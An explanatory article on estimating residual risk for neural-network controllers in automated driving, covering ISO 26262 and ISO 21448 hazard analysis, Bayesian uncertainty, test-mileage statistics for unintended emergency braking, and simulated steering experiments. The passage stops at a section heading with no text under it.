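# Quantified residual risk for learned controllers in safety-critical systems

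## From an uncertain command to a risk figure

A learned controller is software that turns sensor readings into commands using a mapping fitted to data, whereas a conventional controller follows rules written by a programmer. It is usually a neural network, a chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions that can have millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Some of these networks steer a car directly from camera images. When a wrong command can injure someone, the people who build and approve the system need to know how much danger remains once every planned safeguard is in place. Quantified residual risk expresses that remaining danger as a number, typically injuries per hour of operation.

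Much of the safety argument for conventional braking software rests on how people wrote and checked the code. Reviewers can check each line against a requirement, but they cannot do this with a million fitted weights, so the argument for a learned controller relies much more on statistics, which add their own uncertainties.

### Harm, risk and hazard analysis

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out its definitions. Harm is physical injury to people, and severity is an estimate of how bad the injury is. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A system is safe when no unreasonable risk remains, where "unreasonable" means unacceptable by the moral standards of the society concerned. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual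 risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) quotes the standard's definition of residual risk as the risk that remains after safety measures are deployed. Since risk has two components, a single figure only makes sense for a stated severity, such as deaths per hour or injuries of any kind per hour.

Koopman and Widen think this notion of harm is too narrow for driverless cars. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, sometimes because a car had stopped to avoid a crash. Nobody could show definitively that any of these incidents had injured a person, so a figure that counts only crash injuries would assign zero harm to all of them.

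In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone and decide how much protection each one calls for. In *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) analysed delivery vans that drive themselves around a depot. They considered what would happen if each of the system's functions were absent, excessive, too weak or intermittent. They identified eight hazardous events, including loss of braking and unintended acceleration, all ending in a collision with a pedestrian. They rated each event on the three scales of ISO 26262: severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily someone can still avert the harm). A table in the standard converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A up to D, or into "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough.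 The analysis produced six safety goals. The goal of limiting speed and acceleration was rated A for slow driving in a yard with restricted access and C for faster driving with pedestrians nearby. NHTSA (2018), the US road-safety regulator, published a similar analysis of a generic lane-centring system, which produced five vehicle-level goals.

This procedure does not include the probability that the software issues a wrong command. Instead, the ASIL prescribes how rigorously to develop the software, on the assumption that rigour makes failures rarer. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process behind BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system. It explains that the probability is left out because no broadly accepted method exists for validating software reliability statistically.

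### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is protection against malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It assumes that the intended function itself is safe. Werling and colleagues use potholes to show what this leaves out. If nobody wrote a requirement to slow down for bad road surfaces, driving fast over them is not a malfunction, so the analysis does not cover it.

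Learned components cause a related problem. Suppose a system must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most one metre. According to Werling and colleagues, no current perception system meets this requirement with certainty, and intensive testing will always find violations. The car can miss a pedestrian even when the camera works and the code runs as its programmers intended.

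ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 already covers. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of performance. A triggering condition is a condition in the scenario that activates the insufficiency, and hazardous behaviour is the resulting dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle. For example, low sun might expose a detector's weakness with backlit figures, so that the car fails to brake. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explicitly places the insufficiencies of AI components within the scope of ISO 21448 and describes ISO 26262's coverage of them as insufficient.

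*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that these terms are circular: hazardous behaviour is explained by functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, which are themselves defined in terms of hazardous behaviour. Analysts can avoid this by first specifying the vehicle-level behaviour, such as braking for no reason, and then looking for its causes. Werling and colleagues take this approach partly because a false braking manoeuvre has the same consequences on the road whether it comes from a bug, a flipped bit in memory or a misclassified image.

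### Two kinds of posterior

Bayes' rule revises a probability distribution in the light of data. The distribution before the data is the prior, and the one afterwards is the posterior. For a network with weights $w$ and training data $D$,

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior over weights, $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the training data given those weights, and $p(D)$ is a constant that makes the posterior integrate to one. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network keeps the weight posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which assigns some probability to every setting that fits the data reasonably well and that the prior does not rule out.

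When an observation $o$ arrives, such as a camera image, each setting of the weights gives its own answer for the command $u$. The predictive distribution averages those answers over the weight posterior:

$$p(u \mid o, D) = \int p(u \mid o, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes this as an average over an infinite ensemble of networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. In practice, one draws a finite number of weight settings, runs the image through each resulting network and pools the outputs. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses 100 draws. A neural network's posterior has no closed-form expression, so the draws come from one of several approximations.

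The shape of the predictive distribution can matter as much as its centre. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that meets an obstacle in the middle of the road. If half the probability is on steering left and half on steering right, a controller that takes the mean drives straight into the obstacle.

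A failure-rate posterior is a distribution over a different unknown. It treats the component as a closed box that either does its job or fails, and describes how often it fails. Suppose the failure probability could, before testing, lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. After $n$ independent trials with $k$ failures, the posterior is a beta distribution with mean

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

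the estimate that Werling and colleagues use for sensors. A detector with no misses in 1,000 encounters gets 1/1002, about one in a thousand, where the raw frequency would be zero. Nobody has to know anything about the weights to compute this. It does take a clear definition of failure, trials that resemble real use, and a prior.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that with few or no failures, the conclusions depend heavily on the prior. For example, replacing the flat prior with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no particular opinion, halves the estimate after 1,000 trials without a failure, to about 0.0005. With 100 failures in 1,000 trials, the two estimates differ by less than half a percent. Safety-critical components are supposed to have few failures or none, so their risk estimates are sensitive to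 the choice of prior.

So the two posteriors are not interchangeable. The weight posterior gives a spread of commands for a single image, without indicating which command would have been right, whereas the failure-rate posterior describes how often the controller is wrong over many trials and cannot be applied to a particular image.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world, which more data cannot reduce. In Werling and colleagues' driving examples, uncertainty about whether a pedestrian will step into the lane is aleatoric, because collecting data does not make the event rarer. Uncertainty about the exact diameter of the car's wheels is epistemic, because it falls with every measurement after the car starts. The detector above involves both kinds, because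 whether it misses the next pedestrian is a matter of chance, but testers can learn how large that chance is.

In a Bayesian neural network, the spread across weight settings is epistemic, and whatever spread remains under one fixed setting is aleatoric. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out, ordinary training captures only the aleatoric part. For variance the total splits exactly:

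$$\mathrm{Var}(u \mid o, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{Var}(u \mid o, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{w}\big(\mathbb{E}[u \mid o, w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

with $w$ following the weight posterior. Researchers often use a similar split based on entropy, another measure of spread. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the epistemic term in that version can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty further data would really remove.

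Their other point, which is more serious for safety, is that a predictive distribution reflects the modeller's assumptions and design choices and is not guaranteed to match reality. Every plausible setting of the weights can produce the same wrong command, in which case the epistemic term is close to zero even though the command steers the car off the road.

Analysts choose where to draw the line between the two kinds of uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this a decision about where to stop refining the model. For example, an analyst can treat fog as random, or measure it and make it a variable. Werling and colleagues find the distinction useful for deciding what to do next but not crucial to the final sum, since both kinds go into the same calculation.

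### A steering example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. A learned controller issues steering commands on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). Its steering error, the difference between its command and the correct one, follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. In a tight encounter, such as passing a cyclist on a narrow road, an error beyond 0.3 in either direction is dangerous. That threshold is three standard deviations from the mean, so the probability of a dangerous error is 0.0027.

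The car has 0.02 such encounters an hour, one every 50 hours, and a dangerous error leads to harm one time in ten. The rate of harm is therefore

$$0.02 \times 0.0027 \times 0.1 \approx 5.4 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour},$$

or one injury in about 185,000 hours. Werling and colleagues write risk as the same kind of product, with separate factors for collision and injury, and ISO 21448 has a similar formula.

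Now let the true standard deviation be 0.15. The limit of 0.3 is only two standard deviations away, the probability of exceeding it is 0.0455, and the rate of harm is about 17 times higher. Other changes to the assumption about steering error move the figure too:

| Steering error | Probability of a dangerous error | Harm per hour | Relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0027 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
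| Normal, standard deviation 0.15 | 0.0455 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 17 |
| Even odds between those two | 0.0241 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 |
| Heavier tails, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0132 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 |

The third row shows the effect of epistemic uncertainty. An analyst who cannot tell which standard deviation is correct averages the two probabilities, and nearly all of the average comes from the worse case. The last row replaces the normal curve with a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has the same standard deviation but more frequent extreme values. This case would be easy to misjudge in practice, because a few hundred test measurements are enough to estimate a standard deviation fairly well but contain almost no errors as large as 0.3.

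The multiplication also assumes that the 0.0027 holds during the encounters themselves. If the low sun that hides the cyclist also degrades the steering, a value from average driving is too low. Werling and colleagues warn about common causes of this kind.

### What the figure has to withstand

Three questions need answers before anyone relies on 5.4 × 10⁻⁶. One is where the standard deviation of 0.1 comes from. It might be the spread of a Bayesian network's predictive distribution, or it might come from tests that compared commands with correct ones. Only the tests measure error, so anyone who uses the network's spread instead has to show that it tracks the error.

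Another question is where the figure enters a hazard analysis. The 0.02 encounters an hour correspond roughly to exposure, and the one-in-ten chance of harm corresponds roughly to controllability and severity. ISO 26262 has no separate scale for the 0.0027, the only factor that describes the learned controller. The figure fits more easily into ISO 21448, which calls for an acceptance criterion, a level below which the remaining risk counts as reasonable. Even then, the figure covers only one hazard, and Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require adding up the risk of the whole vehicle.

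The last is whether the assumptions behind the figure hold. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) borrows a ladder of uncertainty from economics. On the lower rungs, variances and confidence intervals are enough. Higher up, the doubt is about whether the evidence is complete. At the top, it is about the structure of the situation itself, and reliable quantitative statements are no longer possible. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* calls doubt about a model's variables and categories ontological uncertainty. In the steering example, it would arise from a danger that nobody had thought to count as an encounter, and no choice of standard deviation allows for that.

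## A standard's worked example: unintended emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its software, which may well be learned, predicts a collision. Occasionally it brakes when there is no hazard, and the car behind may hit the braking car. ISO (2022) gives the example of a triggering condition in which an AEB system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. An annex to ISO 21448 uses unintended braking to show how a manufacturer can derive an amount of test driving from accident statistics.

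### Where a number enters the process

Analysts first list the hazardous behaviours and, without using probabilities, check whether each hazard that could follow is generally controllable by the people involved or generally harmless. They drop a behaviour from the analysis if every hazard meets at least one of these criteria. Unintended braking stays in because it can cause a rear-end collision, which is neither generally controllable nor generally harmless. Analysts assign no ASIL, and they do not consider exposure at this stage.

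Each remaining behaviour needs an acceptance criterion, which may be a frequency, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres, or a comparison. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted nudge from a lane-keeping system with the effect of a gust of side wind.

Engineers then look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, change the design where necessary, and set a validation target. A typical target is an endurance run of a given number of hours with no hazardous behaviour. The validation target depends on the test method, but the acceptance criterion, which concerns harm, does not. Testing has to cover known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. After release, engineers monitor cars in the field to check whether the estimate of residual risk was right.

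### Setting the acceptance criterion

ISO 21448 names four rationales for a quantitative criterion:

- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable": the manufacturer keeps reducing the risk until further measures are no longer reasonable.
- GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good": the new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- MEM, minimum endogenous mortality: the system may add only a small amount to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.
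- Positive risk balance: the system must prevent more harm than it causes.

*Safetronic 2025*, a Fraunhofer conference preview, describes a proposal to add "effectively no fleet incidents" to the existing rationales, on the grounds that those rationales do not match the field record of mature safety-critical car systems.

The braking example does not name its rationale. Betschinske and colleagues, who reconstruct it step by step, read it as a positive risk balance: a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions must not cause more of them than it could prevent. The benchmark is therefore the rate at which human drivers run into the car in front. If all vehicles together travel $M$ kilometres a year and have $A$ rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

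$$B = \frac{M}{A}.$$

If $M$ is 600 billion kilometres and $A$ is 60,000 collisions, both invented figures, $B$ is 10 million kilometres. The annex suggests estimating $M$ high and $A$ low, which lengthens $B$ and makes the criterion stricter. A safety factor above 1 tightens it further, so a factor of 2 would allow one unintended braking per 20 million kilometres. Another factor, below 1, adjusts for collisions in the statistics that followed justified braking.

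This benchmark is too strict because it overstates the harm by counting every unintended braking as a collision, when most do not end in one. It is also too lenient because AEB prevents only some of the rear-end collisions that humans cause, so a system that used up the whole allowance could do more harm than good.

### From harm to hours of driving

To allow for brakings that hurt nobody, the annex splits the acceptable rate of harm, $A_H$, into factors:

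$$A_H = R_{HB}\cdot P(E\mid HB)\cdot P(C\mid E)\cdot P(S\mid C).$$

$R_{HB}$ is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour, here unintended brakings per hour. $P(E\mid HB)$ is the probability that the braking happens in a situation where it can cause harm, for instance with another car close behind. $P(C\mid E)$ is the probability that nobody controls the situation, and $P(S\mid C)$ is the probability that the outcome is severe enough to count. These three probabilities correspond to exposure, controllability and severity.

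Suppose that the acceptable rate of harm is $10^{-8}$ per hour and that each of the three probabilities is 0.1 (all invented values). Then

$$R_{HB} = \frac{10^{-8}}{0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1} = 10^{-5} \text{ per hour},$$

or one unintended braking every 100,000 hours.

The next step turns this rate into a test. If brakings occur independently and at a constant rate $R$, their number in $\tau$ hours follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is $e^{-R\tau}$. The run should be long enough that a system with an unacceptable rate would rarely get through it without an event. Setting $e^{-R_{HB}\tau}$ equal to $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the desired confidence, gives the validation target

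$$\tau = \frac{-\ln(1-\alpha)}{R_{HB}}.$$

Most statistics texts use $\alpha$ for the tolerated error instead, so the symbol is easy to misread. At 95% confidence, $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3, so the target is 300,000 hours without unintended braking. Without the three factors, testers would need 300 million hours to demonstrate the rate of $10^{-8}$ directly.

| Confidence | $-\ln(1-\alpha)$ | Hours for a rate of 10⁻⁵ | Hours for a rate of 10⁻⁸ |
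|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.1 | 111,000 | 111 million |
| 95% | 3.0 | 300,000 | 300 million |
| 99% | 4.6 | 461,000 | 461 million |

The annex uses a confidence level of 67%, and the standard sets no minimum. Betschinske and colleagues say that moving from 67% to 99% requires 4.6 times the distance, but the formula gives 4.2. A factor of 4.6 would fit a starting point of 63%.

A hundred test cars driving round the clock would cover 300,000 hours in about four months. They would need more than 340 years to cover 300 million hours, so test driving alone cannot demonstrate an acceptable rate of serious harm. The problem gets worse with more automation. At Level 2 the driver watches the road throughout, while at Level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. For any hazard that an attentive driver would have averted, the controllability factor then moves towards 1 and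 the target grows. Even so, a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, suggests about as much road testing for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the Level 2 derivation would give an infeasible target at higher levels.

A test that allows no events can also fail good systems. A system with exactly $10^{-5}$ unintended braking events per hour has a 5% chance of passing the 300,000-hour run, and one with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. Allowing one event lengthens the run to about 474,000 hours and raises the better system's chance to 92%. Testers must choose a rule in advance. If they keep driving after a failed run to improve the average, an unacceptable system gets another chance to pass by luck, and the stated confidence no longer holds.

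### What the Poisson model assumes

The Poisson model requires that two events practically never coincide, that the expected number of events grows in proportion to the hours driven, and that one event does not change the chance of another. Unintended braking can easily violate the last two conditions. If a sign on a particular bend triggers a false detection, a commuter's car may brake there every morning, while a test fleet that never takes that road records none of these events.

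The rate also changes with the conditions. Suppose a system brakes without cause $10^{-4}$ times per hour in low sun and $10^{-6}$ times per hour otherwise. If low sun makes up 1% of the test hours, the average rate is about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. Customers who drive in low sun 5% of the time experience about $6 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, three times the test rate, with the same software. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate argument that the test routes reproduce the mix of conditions in real use. This argument may be particularly hard to make for a learned detector, because the review of earlier work in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) found no study of whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

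### Objections to the factorisation

In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Lina Putze and four colleagues at the German Aerospace Center keep the annex's idea of splitting harm into conditional probabilities but dispute how the annex does it.

One objection concerns the conditions on each probability. By the chain rule, the last factor should be $P(S\mid C,E,HB)$, the probability of severe harm given everything that led up to it. The shorter $P(S\mid C)$ gives the same answer only if, once control is lost, severity does not depend on $E$ or $HB$. Suppose an analyst takes 0.1 from data on all rear-end collisions, many of which happen at low speed in queues. If the false braking happens mostly under motorway signs, where the right value is 0.4, the tolerable rate of false braking falls to $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, and the test takes 1.2 million hours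 instead of 300,000.

The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. Putze and colleagues use the example of a lorry with plates of ice on its roof. An automated car that does not recognise the danger may follow too closely, so that a falling plate hits it. Or it may start to swerve around a falling plate, stop because a vehicle is in the next lane, and hit the plate. If engineers give both behaviours the full allowance $A_H$, the total risk can reach twice the criterion. The allowance also leaves out braking caused by bugs or broken hardware, which BMW's process includes.

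The annex also takes the three conditional probabilities from field data, as if they were independent of the system. This is easier to defend for AEB, where a human still chooses the route and the distance to the car in front, than for an automated car, which makes those choices itself. If the automated car works only in traffic jams, or mostly uses motorways, it will spend more time behind lorries than the average driver does.

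Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, make the same point with a car that can brake at no more than 4 m/s². For a human driver, analysts can estimate from driving data how often harder braking is needed. An automated car designed to allow for its weak brakes can slow down earlier and leave more room, so the frequency depends on the design that the analysis is supposed to assess. They propose setting a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as fatalities or severe injuries, and then dividing all possible incidents into non-overlapping types. The contributions of all the types to a class must add up to less than its limit. This also addresses the missing sum, although analysts still have to estimate each contribution.

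The last objection, from Putze and colleagues, is that none of the standard's clauses on hazards, triggering conditions or test strategy requires anyone to quantify risk. The mandatory "shall" statements appear only in the abstract objectives of each clause, and the annex with the braking example is guidance, so a manufacturer can comply using only qualitative criteria. In civil aviation, by contrast, catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than $10^{-9}$ times per hour. Putze and colleagues also see the two yes-or-no questions as a step back from the ASIL ratings in ISO 26262, and find no justification for the change. A second edition is in preparation, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, dates the start of the working-draft study to 3 July 2026.

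### A bound that adds up the causes

In place of the single product, Putze and colleagues propose an upper bound that covers every known chain from a triggering condition $T$ through a hazardous behaviour $B$ and a hazardous event $E$ to the harm $H$:

$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B\mid T)\,P(E\mid B,T)\,P(H\mid E,B,T).$$

A hazardous event here is a hazard combined with a scenario in which it can do harm, such as sudden braking with a car close behind. The bound holds even if the chains are not independent, because the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If the chains often occur together, the bound overstates the risk, and correcting it requires estimates of how often they do.

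One chain of events from unintended braking to injury might start with a misleading sign. Suppose the car has a probability of 0.1 of meeting such a sign in a given hour and a probability of $10^{-5}$ of braking for it. The probability that another car is close behind is 0.1, and the probability that injury follows is 0.05. The product is $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. If a second chain, starting with a shadow under a bridge, contributes $4 \times 10^{-9}$, the total is $9 \times 10^{-9}$, which meets a criterion of $10^{-8}$.

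A figure for a learned detector would be used here as $P(B\mid T)$, the probability that the car brakes when the misleading sign appears. Testers can estimate it by showing the detector many such signs, which is far quicker than waiting to meet them on the road. The other factors and every additional chain still need evidence for the particular system.

The bound holds only if the harm always arises through a chain on the list. A chain that nobody has thought of, contributing just $2 \times 10^{-9}$, would take the total in this example past the criterion without changing the calculated figure. The original formula has the same weakness, but its test of 300,000 hours on the road could reveal a cause that the engineers had not anticipated, which tests built from a list of known triggers cannot do.

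### Attempts to shorten the drive

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving. For each, they asked whether the saving can be calculated, what could invalidate the result, what is still missing before anyone can use the method, and how much testers need to know about the system's internals. They describe their ratings as subjective. The factorisation of $A_H$ does comparatively well, provided analysts check the dependencies between its factors.

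Some of the methods, most plainly lowering the required confidence, change the statistics without adding information about the car. Changing the prior can have a similar effect. A flat prior on the rate of unintended braking gives the 300,000 hours in the example, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 192,000 because it puts relatively more weight on rates near zero. A manufacturer could also build a prior from earlier vehicles, but there is no standard way to do this, and small software changes can alter behaviour enough to make the old data misleading. The review recommends the flat prior for now.

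Sequential testing, in which testers evaluate the evidence as it comes in, saves less testing than one might expect. To be shorter than the shortest ordinary test at 99% confidence, a sequential test would need to have at least a 92% chance of failing a system that is good enough. Its main benefit is that testers do not have to start again after an unintended braking.

Other methods measure something that happens more often than the hazardous behaviour. An AEB system may wrongly predict a collision many times for each time it brakes. Suppose no more than one false prediction in 100 leads to braking. The tolerable rate of false predictions is then $10^{-3}$ per hour, which testers can demonstrate at 97.5% confidence in about 3,700 hours. But they also have to show that the one-in-100 figure is right. At the same confidence, this takes about 370 false predictions, none of which leads to braking.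 At one false prediction per 1,000 hours, collecting them takes 370,000 hours of driving, more than the original test. The method saves time only if the false predictions come from somewhere else, such as recordings made with older vehicles. Someone then has to prove that the old recordings provoke the same kinds of error, and the review found no established way to do this.

Extreme value analysis also works with frequent events. It measures how close the car comes to the hazardous behaviour, fits a curve to the closest approaches and extrapolates to the behaviour itself. In work by Åsljung and colleagues that the review discusses, this method needed much less driving than a conventional test to predict collision rates consistent with traffic statistics. But the result depended heavily on the measure of closeness, and there are no agreed criteria for choosing one.

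Redundancy can also shorten the tests if a car has several independent channels and needs only one of them to work. Few manufacturers could afford a complete second AEB system, so this usually applies to parts such as individual sensors. The tests shorten by less if the redundant parts share weaknesses.

The remaining methods use different data. Testers can choose routes where trouble is likely and correct for that choice afterwards, but nobody has produced the statistical description of whole routes that the correction requires. They can replay old recordings through new software, as the industry already does during development, but a new camera or a different mounting position makes the recordings unrepresentative. They can also run selected scenarios in simulation or on a test track. Researchers expect this last approach to shape future safety testing, but the review found no agreed threshold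 for how much of the range of possible scenarios the tests must cover.

None of the ten methods is both broadly accepted and fully worked out, and Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none can replace road testing entirely. Even scenario-based testing needs road data to determine which scenarios to test.

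## A Bayesian neural network that steers a simulated car

Using a bound like the one Putze and colleagues propose requires knowing the probability that a learned controller misbehaves once a triggering condition is present. In 2019, Michelmore and colleagues tried to find such a probability for a Bayesian neural network that steers a car from camera images. They worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where collisions harmed no one and damaged nothing, and they could repeat the same drive as often as necessary.

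### The controller and its posterior

The controller is a modified PilotNet, a network design from the chip maker NVIDIA that maps a camera image to a steering angle. It takes greyscale images of 64 by 48 pixels from one forward-facing camera and controls only the steering. Michelmore and colleagues divided the steering range, from −1 to 1, into steps of 0.1. For each image, the network assigns a probability to every step, and the car uses the most likely one. The training data came from manual driving and the simulator's autopilot. They covered a right turn on a roundabout and a straight road with and without a stationary vehicle in the way, all in clear weather at noon.

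The team compared three approximations to the weight posterior:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) generates a long chain of weight settings, each derived from the one before, so that in the long run every setting turns up in proportion to its posterior probability. It assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior and becomes exact as the chain grows, but it needs a great deal of computing.
- Variational inference (VI) assumes a simple shape, here a normal distribution, and adjusts it until it lies as close to the posterior as that shape allows.
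- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units each time it processes an image. Repeated passes over one image give different answers, and their spread serves as the measure of uncertainty.

All three methods estimated a posterior over the weights of only the last few layers. The earlier layers, which extract visual features from the image, kept fixed weights, which the HMC and VI versions took from the dropout network. The posterior therefore captures uncertainty about how to turn features into a steering command, but not about the features themselves. If the fixed layers produce nearly the same features for a flooded road as for a dry one, every draw from the posterior will steer as if the road were dry.

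### Safety of a drive and confidence in a command

Michelmore and colleagues define two probabilities. Probabilistic safety is the probability that the car stays safe for a whole stretch of driving:

$$\eta_1 = P\big(x_k \in X \ \text{for all } k \in [0,T] \,\big|\, \pi\big).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the simulated world at time step $k$, $X$ is the set of safe states, $T$ is the end of the stretch, and $\pi$ is the rule that assigns a command to each image. The randomness comes from the traffic, the weather and the camera noise, not from $\pi$, which is deterministic. The weight posterior helps determine the commands but does not appear in the calculation of $\eta_1$, so testers could calculate the same quantity for an ordinary neural network or a controller written by hand.

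Real-time decision confidence does use the posterior. For an image $o$ it is

$$\eta_2 = P_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big(|f^{w}(o) - \pi(o)| \le \varepsilon\big),$$

where $f^{w}(o)$ is the command from the network with weights $w$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. In words, $\eta_2$ is the share of the posterior that lies close to the command the car takes. It is low when the commands are widely spread, and also when they form separate clusters. For the obstacle that half the posterior would pass on the left and half on the right, $\eta_2$ is about 0.5 whichever side the car picks.

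If every plausible network steers straight into the obstacle, $\eta_2$ is 1 and $\eta_1$ is 0.

### How many runs an estimate takes

Each simulated run either stays safe or does not, so the natural estimate $\hat\eta_1$ is the share of safe runs among $n$ independent ones. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the family of results known as Chernoff bounds, limits the chance that this estimate is off by more than $\theta$:

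$$P\big(|\hat\eta_1 - \eta_1| > \theta\big) \le 2e^{-2n\theta^2}.$$

To keep the right-hand side below a chosen value $\gamma$, one takes logarithms and solves for $n$:

$$n > \frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\theta^2}.$$

Michelmore and colleagues call $\gamma$ the confidence, but it is the probability that the estimate is off by more than $\theta$, so 95% confidence means $\gamma = 0.05$. With $\theta = 0.05$ as well, the formula gives 738 runs. The bound is practical because testers know $n$ before they start and can spread the runs over many computers.

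The required number of runs grows as $1/\theta^2$, so an error of $10^{-6}$ takes about $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ runs. For rare failures, the failure-free test from the braking example needs far fewer. It takes about $3/p$ runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability per run is below $p$.

| Size of $\theta$ or $p$ | Runs to estimate safety to within $\theta$ | Failure-free runs to show a failure probability below $p$ |
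|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 million | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 trillion | 3.0 million |

At ten seconds a run, one simulator working in real time would finish the 3 million runs in a little under a year and the 1.8 trillion runs in about 580,000 years. The general bound requires so many runs because it has to hold for every safety probability, including 0.5, where the results of individual runs vary most. The 3-million-run test gives only an upper limit on the failure probability.

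The guarantee covers only chance variation among simulated runs. If CARLA's rain hides less of the road than real rain does, the probability estimated from three million runs will be very precise but wrong for real roads.

The same formula applies to $\eta_2$, with posterior draws in place of runs, but the car must sample while it drives. With 100 draws per image, the bound guarantees $\eta_2$ only to within 0.14. Even the less conservative normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.09 for values near 0.65. Errors of this size matter because the warning system in the next experiment uses thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. The early layers are fixed, so the computer saves time by rerunning only the last few for each draw.

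### Stopping before an obstacle

For the collision test, the team placed the car 40 metres from an obstacle on a straight road. They ran the controller without any protection, observed how its uncertainty changed on the approach, and chose thresholds for three kinds of warning. When $\eta_2$ fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. Below 0.6, it braked and prompted the operator to take over. The third warning used mutual information, an entropy-based measure of disagreement among the weight settings. If this exceeded 0.45 while $\eta_2$ was still high, the car only slowed down.

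With the VI network, the safety probability in unfamiliar conditions rose from 0.00 to 0.90, and both estimates have an error of up to 0.05. In the situation the network was trained for, the probability stayed at 1.00 and the car issued no takeover requests, so the thresholds did not improve safety by constantly stopping the car.

This is a real gain, although one approach in ten still ended in a collision. It came entirely from stopping and calling for help, because the steering was as bad as before. The team had also set the thresholds after seeing uncertainty spike in front of this kind of obstacle. The result is therefore good evidence that a threshold can distinguish that obstacle from an open road, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a fallen cyclist or a patch of ice.

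The perfect score of 1.00 is an estimate with an error of 0.05, so it is still compatible with a failure in one run out of 20. If it came from 738 runs without a failure, a test based on failure-free runs would lower that limit to about 0.4%. In the invented steering example, the probability of a dangerous error was 0.27%, and demonstrating that would take roughly 1,100 runs without a failure.

### The roundabout in the rain

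In the other experiment, the car started about ten metres from a roundabout and had to take the first exit without leaving a marked corridor. Michelmore and colleagues varied the weather to test how well controllers trained in clear weather at noon would perform.

| Approximation | Estimated safety (error up to 0.05) | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.766 | Widely varying paths, many of them outside the corridor |
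| VI | 0.91 | Consistent across weathers, sometimes veered into the centre lane |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 | Perfect in the training weather, 0.87 before rain was included |

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, so a test limited to those conditions (clear noon) would have ranked it first, but it ranked last overall.

The fall from 0.87 to 0.58 also depends on how much rain the experimenters included in the test. Even if the dropout controller failed every time in the rain, at least a third of all runs would have to be rainy to lower the average that far. In a town where it rains during 5% of drives, the same controller, also failing every time it rained, would score about 0.83. As with low sun in the braking example, the average depends on the mix of conditions, so separate figures for each kind of weather would be more useful in a hazard analysis.

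The team suggests retraining the dropout network in all weather conditions and expects it would then reach a perfect score. That is plausible for the conditions included in training, but some could be overlooked. In the experiment, the safety estimate worked well as a way to identify missing data.

### Why a closer approximation can steer worse

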